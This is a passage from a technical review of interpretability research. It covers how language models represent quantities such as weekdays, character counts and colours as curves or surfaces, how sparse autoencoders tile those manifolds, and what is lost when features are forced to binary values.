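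The formula follows the linear representation hypothesis closely, because every feature is a single direction with a strength. The formula has no component that represents a curve or a surface.

### Curves inside language models

The days of the week form a cycle, which a single direction cannot represent well because it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. A group of separate features can also take up several dimensions, so their definition excludes groups whose members can vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, and groups in which only one member is present at a time, such as dog breeds with one direction each.

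Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the points for the days of the week and the months of the year lay on circles in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation vector to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

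In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters so far in a line of text. Some texts break every line before a fixed number of characters, so a model has to track this count to predict the line breaks. It receives tokens instead of characters, so it must add up the tokens' lengths. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions accounted for 95% of their variance.

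A linear probe, which predicts the count from a single direction, also did well, with an R² of 0.985. Good prediction from one direction therefore doesn't show that the activations lie along a line.

The curve affects the model's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction of whether the line would end. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to produce this effect. Removing that part harmed predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions.

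They argue that a curve suits this task because, by winding through six dimensions, it keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length. Keeping 150 counts distinguishable on a line would require vectors of very different lengths, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

A curve also lets an attention layer compare two quantities. Suppose the character count n and the line width w are positions on a unit circle, at angles of a·n and a·w. Their dot product is cos(a(w − n)), which is largest when n equals w. On a line, the dot product would be n × w, which keeps growing as n increases. If the layer first rotates the count by 5a, the peak moves to n = w − 5, so the layer can detect when five characters remain. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, parts of an attention layer perform rotations like this. One raises the highest cosine similarity between count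 and width vectors from about 0.25 to nearly 1, and others use different offsets.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extended the search to ages, temperatures and colours. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, prompts such as "They are 40 years old", covering 99 ages, 150 temperatures and about 900 colour codes. In layer 19, the representations of ages and of temperatures each lay along a line-like path, while those of colours formed a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness.

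They then tested whether positions along these layouts affect the output. For temperature, they divided the range into five to ten groups and found the centre of each group's activation vectors. They added points between neighbouring centres, shifted a prompt's activation vector to each point in turn, and recorded the probabilities of words from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the right order. This shows that the positions affect later layers, but not that the model itself ever uses the points between the centres.

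### Do the points between weekdays mean anything?

Comparing paths gives stronger evidence that the curve matters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the centres for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved activation vectors from start to end, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, while on straight paths probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Across the four tasks, straight paths took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as curved paths did.

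*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes the interpretation of the weekday circle as continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed activations at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where a blend of two vectors turns almost directly into a blend of probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, in a pattern that looked like seven steps.

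They also looked for inputs that might occupy the space between days:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours. Clock times did shift it, but by at most 6.3°, when neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours.
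- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" did not put the activation vector between the two days. It stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle. At an even split, the distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than in prompts that named one day with certainty.
- **Ordinary text.** In excerpts from web pages, the context shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the activation vectors formed seven clusters.

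The weekday circle is therefore easier to interpret in terms of features than its shape suggests. Each day has a direction from the centre, and distance along that direction reflects confidence, much as a coefficient does in the linear representation hypothesis. The order of the days is still spatial information. Such an order can come from how often words occur together, as Prieto and colleagues showed for the months of the year.

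Weekdays are a hard case for the continuous account because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They found that part of the step pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names. Character counts are probably closer to a continuous code. Probes for the count are typically off by about five characters, which suggests that neighbouring counts overlap instead of forming separate clusters.

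### Eight detectors on a circle

A set of on/off features can record a position on a continuous curve. Take a circle with eight detectors centred at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, each active over 67.5°. The detector at 0° is active from −33.75° to 33.75°, and the one at 45° is active from 11.25° to 78.75°, so they overlap. The pattern of active detectors changes every 22.5°:

| Position | Active detectors |
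|---|---|
| −11.25° to 11.25° | 0° |
| 11.25° to 33.75° | 0° and 45° |
| 33.75° to 56.25° | 45° |
| 56.25° to 78.75° | 45° and 90° |
| 78.75° to 101.25° | 90° |

Eight overlapping detectors have 16 edges, so they divide the circle into 16 arcs of 22.5°. Without overlap, they would divide it into eight arcs of 45°. Someone who knows which detectors are on can guess the middle of the arc and be wrong by at most 11.25°. This is coarse coding on a circle, but the detectors could be features of a sparse autoencoder instead of units in the network.

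Graded responses allow a more precise estimate of the angle. Suppose the detector centred at angle c outputs ReLU(cos(θ − c) − 0.8315) for a point at angle θ. This is the sparse autoencoder's encoder formula with a bias of −0.8315, and the output is zero when the point is more than 33.75° from the centre.

| Position | Detector at 0° | Detector at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 20° | 0.11 | 0.07 |
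| 25° | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 30° | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The same two detectors are on in every row, but their strengths give the position within the arc. Where only one detector is on, its strength gives the distance from its centre but not which side the angle is on, so 5° and −5° produce the same activations. Detectors active over slightly more than 90° would remove this ambiguity, because at least two would always be on.

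Gurnee and colleagues found a similar arrangement for character counts. Ten sparse autoencoder-like features cover overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, and for most counts two or three are active. If each feature were read only as on or off, ten such features could divide 150 counts into at most 21 stretches of about seven characters each. When their strengths are included, the features closely reproduce the whole curve. The researchers call the features and the curve dual descriptions of the same representation.

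As in other coarse codes, the Hamming distance between on/off patterns reflects the distance between angles only when the angles are close. The Hamming distance from the pattern at 0° rises to 2 at 45°, but it is also 2 at 90° and 180°. Information about longer distances has to come from the chain of overlaps around the circle or from the directions of the features.

The training loss helps explain why a sparse autoencoder uses so many features for one circle. Four directions at right angles can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1, with activations that sum to 1.27 on average. The average sum falls to 1.05 with eight directions and 1.01 with 16, so adding features lowers the penalty on activity, but by less each time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports a slight reduction of this kind in a toy experiment with a circle. It also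 warns that an autoencoder may cover a curve with features that it could have used for rarer concepts.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear representation hypothesis by replacing each direction with a manifold. An activation vector is then a sum of points,

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ,

where each m is a point on the manifold of one concept present in the input. A sentence about a cold Tuesday might add a point on the temperature manifold to a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this becomes the original hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues present the sum as a working model, not as an established fact about networks.

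They say that a sparse autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of features can rebuild every point on it:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold,

where the sum runs over the group, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and ε is the permitted error. The group may have at most k features, where k is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. A circle has k = 2 although a single angle describes a position on it, and a sphere has k = 3.

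A theorem gives three conditions for a group of k directions to capture a manifold. The directions must span the manifold's subspace, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the manifold's points accurately. The cosine similarity between any two directions in the whole dictionary must also stay below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, which is 0.33 for a circle and 0.2 for a sphere.

The theorem covers an idealised procedure for choosing coefficients, and a trained encoder may do worse. The procedure can use negative coefficients, which ReLU rules out. Combinations of two directions with no negative coefficients cover less than half of a circle centred on the origin, so a ReLU autoencoder needs at least three features to represent the whole circle.

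When an autoencoder assigns more than k features to a manifold, each feature can specialise in part of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, the features divide the manifold into patches with little overlap. In dilution, several redundant features cover every region, and the group of active features changes gradually across the manifold.

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
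|---|---|---|---|
| Features used for the manifold | No more than its dimensions | Many | Many |
| Features active at one point | The whole group | One or a few | A changing, redundant subset |
| Where the position is recorded | In the strengths | Mostly in which features are active | In both |

The same curve can therefore look graded or nearly binary depending on how the autoencoder divides it. Features that switch on and off along a curve do not show that the layer itself has a near-binary code.

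To test these ideas, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, six of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each example was the sum of points from four of the manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on two million examples and varied the number of active features from 3 to 25.

When few features were active, unrelated manifolds shared features, and when many were active, redundant features covered each manifold. Compact groups of features reconstructed the manifolds best between these extremes, at about four active features. Even then, they cannot have captured the manifolds completely, because four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average, and four coefficients are too few to set ten coordinates.

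Researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. For each manifold, they added features one at a time and measured how much of the variance the group explained. The explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more features than the manifold has dimensions, so the autoencoders were in the dilution regime. On the manifold for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

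### Which features are active together

If many features share a manifold, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. Similar directions are an unreliable guide, because features that capture a manifold can be perpendicular to one another, and features that tile distant parts of it can also point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead reduced each feature to on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

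P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j are related after accounting for the other features. For two features with h = 0 and J = −1, each state with exactly one feature on is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as each state with both on or both off. Captured manifolds should give positive couplings because their features are active together. Shattered manifolds should give negative couplings, and diluted ones should give a mixture.

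The circle of eight detectors shows why on/off data can be enough to recover the detectors' order. Each pair of neighbouring detectors is active together on 6.25% of the circle, compared with 3.5% if they were independent, and no other pair is ever active together. Linking every pair that overlaps therefore gives a ring of all eight in the right order, without any information about strengths or directions.

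In the artificial data, strong couplings, whether positive or negative, identified groups of features that matched the true manifolds. Rebuilding vectors from each group then recovered the manifolds' shapes. This reconstruction used the features' strengths and directions, so the on/off patterns identified the groups but did not provide the full geometry.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that no one had chosen in advance, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. On three known manifolds, simple rates of joint activity separated the groups about as clearly as the Ising model did. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several manifolds blur the groups.

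### Naming or steering one tile

A researcher who looks at only one detector on the circle may mistake part of a quantity for a separate concept. The detector at 45° is easy to name because it responds to a definite range of inputs, but the name doesn't show how it relates to the detectors on either side. A researcher might label a feature for 35–55 characters "middle of the line", which would be wrong for text with a different line width.

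The boundaries between tiles can also be arbitrary. The eight detectors would cover the circle just as well if they were all rotated by 20°, so two autoencoders trained on the same layer could produce different lists of features. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual features matched poorly across their autoencoders, but the coordinates that the features gave to points on a manifold matched well.

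Steering with one tile causes a different problem. Suppose the activation vector is at 0° on a circle of radius 1, which is the point (1, 0), and the aim is to move it to 90°, the point (0, 1). The usual method adds a multiple of the target feature's direction:

| Amount added at 90° | Resulting point | Angle | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 45° | 1.4 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 72° | 3.2 |
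| 10 | (1, 10) | 84° | 10.0 |

The vector never reaches 90°, and it moves farther from the circle with each increase. A correct move has to remove the old position as well as add the new one. Steering towards the opposite side has another problem, because adding 1 in the direction of 180° puts the vector at the centre, where it has no angle. Adding 2 puts it exactly on target. This sudden change resembles the jumps Wurgaft and colleagues saw on straight paths.

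Steering can also fail for a concept that has a single direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, under the linear representation hypothesis, the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that best reads it. Adding the reading direction may then barely change the feature. The two directions can't be almost perpendicular if both vectors have lengths close to 1.

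### The case for directions

Direction-based features are still useful despite these results. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are linear in a broader sense, since each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions and the model adds it to other features. They reject only the claim that every feature has just one dimension. They also found few interpretable circles beyond days, months and years, and could not tell whether others are rare or their method missed them.

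One reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions is that much of their computation consists of multiplying vectors by weights and adding them, and later layers can easily apply these operations to a concept that has its own direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that layer normalisation, which rescales activation vectors, may favour directions because rescaling leaves them unchanged. It concludes that the strong hypothesis is almost certainly false for language models, but that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range.

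In the dispute over weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found that clock time varied mainly along a single direction, almost perpendicular to the weekday circle. Moving activations along this "late–early" direction changed the predicted time by one to two hours, while moving them equally far around the circle had almost no effect, so the direction better describes what the model uses for clock time.

Directions are also easier to find than curves, because a researcher must know which quantity to vary before fitting a curve. That quantity is easy to identify for character counts but hard for a concept such as sarcasm. Gurnee and colleagues discovered their curve only after finding a family of counting features with a method similar to a sparse autoencoder. They call the large number of separate features a "complexity tax", which the curve reduces.

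A newer kind of autoencoder is designed to keep both advantages by activating directions in groups. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, in which only a few groups are active for each input and graded coefficients within a group record the position on its manifold. On artificial sums of manifolds, single groups recovered 93–97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for single features of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. That comparison favours groups, because one direction cannot rebuild a manifold with several dimensions.

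Fel and colleagues also applied the method to InceptionV1, an image classifier with well-known units that each detect curves of a particular orientation. They found that these units all read from one continuous manifold. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that even when directions are grouped, training may leave a concept spread over several groups, and proposes using information about objects in images to guide the grouping.

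## What is lost when features are forced to be on or off?

A feature in a sparse autoencoder has a strength as well as an on/off state. Researchers can usually describe the inputs that switch a feature on, but they can rarely explain why its strength is 0.4 on one input and 4 on another. Several groups have tried to avoid this problem by allowing features, or the units of the network itself, only two values. The resulting drop in performance is a rough measure of how much information the strengths carried.

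### What a label leaves out

Labels often fit a feature's strongest activations but not its weak ones. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that an automatic labelling method linked to special characters and symbols in code. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature was active inside the documentation of Python programs. In the lowest 30%, it was also active in many kinds of text unrelated to code.

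Treating a single unit as on or off can also hide some of the concepts it responds to. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the activations of 128 units in image classifiers into ranges and labels each range separately. About 85% of the units responded to unrelated concepts when all ranges were counted, compared with 31% in earlier work that looked only at the highest range. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because more ranges give more chances to find an unrelated concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that some units in language models respond to different concepts at different activation strengths. When these ranges barely overlap, the strength of the activation indicates which concept the unit is responding to.

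Features with high peak activations tend to be easier to label. *From What to How* (2025) found this for autoencoder features in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. But it assessed each feature using the 20 images that activated it most, so it didn't test weak activations.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, adopt a strict test of whether an on/off label is complete. If only the on/off state matters, replacing one "on" value with any other that occurs on normal inputs should not affect the model's performance. If performance drops, the explanation also has to cover how strongly the feature is on.

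Some methods ignore how strongly a feature is active. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) records only whether each feature is present, because strength is not yet well understood. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores each feature by how much information its on/off state gives about which of two datasets an input came from. A feature that is on equally often in both datasets scores zero, even if it is ten times as strong in one of them.

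### Training features with two values

Quirke and colleagues built the restriction into training. They started with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations, and added a step that turns every remaining positive activation into 1:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec.

Apart from the Binarise step, this is an ordinary TopK autoencoder, with the features' directions in W_dec. Whenever a feature is on, it adds the same vector to the reconstruction x̂, so it can't contribute a little for one input and a lot for another.

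Gradient descent can't train this step directly, because a tiny change in a weight almost never turns a 0 into a 1, so the gradient is zero. Quirke and colleagues therefore used a straight-through estimator. The features are 0 or 1 when the network computes its output, but the gradient calculation uses the slope of a sigmoid instead of the step's. This slope is largest near the cut-off, so the inputs closest to switching a feature have the most influence on how it is trained.

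Most of the experiments used transcoders, which predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. The main focus was on skip-transcoders, which also add a linear function of the input, W_skip x, to the prediction. This linear path is not binary, so some graded information can reach the output without passing through any feature.

They trained these coders on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, which have 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For the smaller model, they varied k from 16 to 128 and trained each coder from three random starts. They then replaced the layer's output with the coder's prediction and measured how much the model's next-token loss rose.

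To score interpretability, they sampled 100 features from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 passages covering its full range of strengths. Using only the explanation, it then tried to tell 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that did not. A "detection" score rates these judgements of whole passages, and a "fuzzing" score rates similar judgements of highlighted tokens. Both use

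F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct "active" answers, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Answering "active" every time would give 100/150, or about 0.67, so a score near that level says little for an explanation.

### Clearer labels, worse predictions

In SmolLM2-135M, the binary coders matched or beat the continuous ones on average fuzzing score in every layer and at every k, but they raised the model's next-token loss more. When each feature was weighted by how often it was active, the binary coders also lost their advantage in interpretability and were often worse than the continuous ones.

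The cause was a group of very frequent features. In layer 9, one binary feature was on for more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was on for more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues examined a frequent binary feature and found no recognisable theme in it.

A few such features can greatly change the weighted average. Suppose 99 features are each on for 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one is on for 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is only 0.57. The weighted average matters more for explaining how a model processes a particular text, because it describes a typical feature that is active on a given token, rather than a typical entry in the list of features.

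The larger model gave a different result:

| Score for SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

In the larger model, the binary coder scored higher even after weighting, and three of the four continuous scores were about what always answering "active" would give. Each coder was trained only once, so this is weak evidence that binarisation works better in larger models. But only the smaller model's results support the finding of no gain after weighting.

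Binary features also did well in sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a concept from only a few features. Quirke and colleagues ran this test on SmolLM2-135M before and after fine-tuning the coders to bring the model's predictions closer to the original ones:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
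| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The binary coders scored lower in layer 0 and higher in the other three layers, both before and after fine-tuning, although the paper says they did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. The gap in layer 0 may come from the training method. Another binary coder, which divided the features into k groups, kept the largest in each and used a different gradient estimate, scored 69.5 there without fine-tuning.

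The interpretability scores are probably too high for both kinds of coder. One binary feature got a perfect score for an explanation about searching, even though it was off for several uses of the word "search". The passages without the feature were chosen at random, so few of them would have revealed such misses.

### Did the ambiguity move elsewhere?

Quirke and colleagues suggest that training moved the information from weak activations into the frequent features. They suspect, but say they can't prove, that some polysemanticity (one feature responding to unrelated things) can't be removed. If so, nobody could fully break a network's activations down into interpretable features. They compare this with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that the mind is not built from logical atoms.

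The results fit this suggestion but don't establish it, because the study did not trace any information from weak activations to frequent features. The frequent features could also record graded quantities. A two-valued feature carries the most information, up to 1 bit per token, when it is on half the time, compared with about 0.01 bits when it is on for 0.1% of tokens. Training a coder without strengths may therefore favor frequent features, which could be hard to label even if they don't mix unrelated concepts. Researchers could check this by testing whether the frequent features together predict the strengths in a continuous coder for the same layer.

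Hard-to-label features can't simply be left out. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of a binary transcoder by interpretability, divided them into groups with equal total activity, and switched off one group at a time. All but two groups, both made up of highly interpretable features, had about the same effect on the model's loss.

They propose combining binary and continuous features, since only some concepts are a matter of degree. They do not recommend binary coders for most purposes.

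### A binary autoencoder without a fixed k

Binarisation may not inevitably produce features that are on for many inputs. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a binary autoencoder with a penalty that discourages such features. The number of features that can be on at once is not fixed, and a feature is on whenever its summed input is zero or more. For a feature that is on for a share p of the inputs in a batch, the penalty is proportional to −p log₂ p. The penalty is therefore about 50 times larger for a feature that is on half the time than for one that is on for 0.1% of inputs. A second penalty discourages features from varying together. In the trained autoencoder, most features were rarely on, whereas some features of ordinary autoencoders were on for a large share of inputs.

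Cho and colleagues also report no significant difference in reconstruction error between their autoencoder and ordinary ones, but their figures show a cost:

| Layer | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Binary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 9 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 11 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 14 | 0.03 | 30 | 40 |
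| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 20 | 6 | 50 | 70 |

The binary autoencoder's error was 25–100% higher than the TopK autoencoder's in every layer, and more than ten times the ReLU autoencoder's in three layers. The errors are in thousandths.

Even these figures don't isolate the effect of binarisation, because the autoencoders could use different numbers of features at once. The TopK version kept 15 per input, while the binary version had no fixed limit, and extra features can make up for missing strengths. Quirke and colleagues compared coders with the same k, which is a fairer test. They also measured the effect on next-token predictions, which a small error in an important direction can make much worse, while Cho and colleagues measured only the distance between the original and reconstructed vectors. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, though, because Quirke and colleagues' binary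 coders also explained less of the variance in the activations.

Another experiment by Cho and colleagues shows more directly how much the strengths matter. They combined several binary values into one number before the reconstruction, so each direction could have 2, 4, 8 or 16 strengths. In layer 11, the error fell from 11.0 thousandths with two strengths to 7.7 with four and 6.6 with sixteen. Going from two strengths to four gave three quarters of the improvement, so even a coarse record of strength recovered much of the lost information.

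Cho and colleagues suggest that their binary autoencoder splits continuous attributes, such as colour values, into several features, much like tiling. The binary autoencoder had more active features than the TopK autoencoder in four of the five layers, but a lower average interpretability score in all five. The scoring method may also leave out frequent features, because for each token it uses only the ten features whose state is most unusual, and the state of a feature that is on half the time is never very unusual.

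### Binarising the network itself

An autoencoder's errors may come from its own training as well as from the loss of feature strengths. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided this problem by binarising the activations of the language models themselves. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit had few connections, which made the model's calculations easier to trace.

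They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15. The part that remained was the circuit for that task. Its nodes were hidden units, attention channels, and the points where layers read from or wrote to single entries of the residual stream.

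They then put a step function at every node:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise.

The two levels, ℓ and r, can differ from node to node and don't have to be 0 and 1. To find starting values, Gao and colleagues tried cut-offs at a quarter, a half and three quarters of each node's range. For each cut-off, they set the levels to the average activations below and above it, then kept the pair that did the least damage. Training began with the original activations and gradually replaced them with the step. The setting that controlled this blend fell from 1 to 0 as the fifth power of the fraction of training time remaining, reaching 0.03 halfway through.

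Many circuits could still do their tasks when their nodes were limited to two values, although the results were noisy. With the number of non-zero weights held constant, this binarisation tended to do less damage in larger models. At a constant total size, models with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits, but binarisation tended to do more damage. This may be because a node with few connections has to carry several distinctions in one value.

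Some nodes that seemed impossible to binarise were still easy to understand. One had three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of some attention channels increased steadily along the text, which made the model attend more to recent tokens.

The circuit for closing lists shows why a feature's strength can matter. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one entry of the residual stream. This entry is larger in nested lists. A second head makes the model close two brackets instead of one only when this entry exceeds a threshold.

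Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. With the same two brackets among 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and found it in the full model and in ordinary transformers of similar ability. The label "on inside nested lists" would fit the entry on short lists, but a reader couldn't use it to predict the failure on long ones.

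### One three-level unit or two switches

Consider a simplified version of the three-valued node, a unit h that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Two binary units can replace it:

| Position in the code | h | a: "inside a list" | b: "inside a nested list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside one list | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inside a nested list | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, h = a + b, so wh = wa + wb for any weight w. If a later unit gives a and b a weight of w each instead of giving h a weight of w, it receives the same input, and the network's output does not change.

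The main gain is that each new unit has a complete on/off label. Researchers can also switch off b to remove the distinction between single and nested lists without affecting a. Later units can use the pair more flexibly because a − b equals 1 only inside a single list, while no single cut-off on h separates its middle value from both of the others.

When two on/off features, a and b, replace the single quantity h, each needs its own label, and the relation between them needs a separate explanation. Neither activation alone shows that b can be on only when a is on. A third level of nesting could raise h to 3, but a and b would stay at 1. If the signal weakened as a list grew longer, h would fall gradually, while b would switch off at a single token with no earlier sign that it was near its threshold.

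Adding thresholds reduces the information lost, as *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (2026) notes for converting graded inputs into binary ones. But recording a value between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes 49 thresholds. Six binary digits are also enough, though the last digit is on in 32 separate stretches of the range and so has no simple label. If the values are evenly spread, each digit is on half the time, so some of the frequent features that Quirke and colleagues found could be digits of this kind.

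How much the strengths matter also depends on the task. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer in which at most 10% of the units were active for any input. On 73 classification tasks, the accuracy of binary networks, whose active units all output 1, was less than 0.4 percentage points below that of networks with graded outputs at every layer width. On 48 tasks with a numerical target, the binary networks explained 1 to 4 percentage points less of the target's variance at every width. These networks were binary throughout training, so their weights could adapt to the missing strengths.
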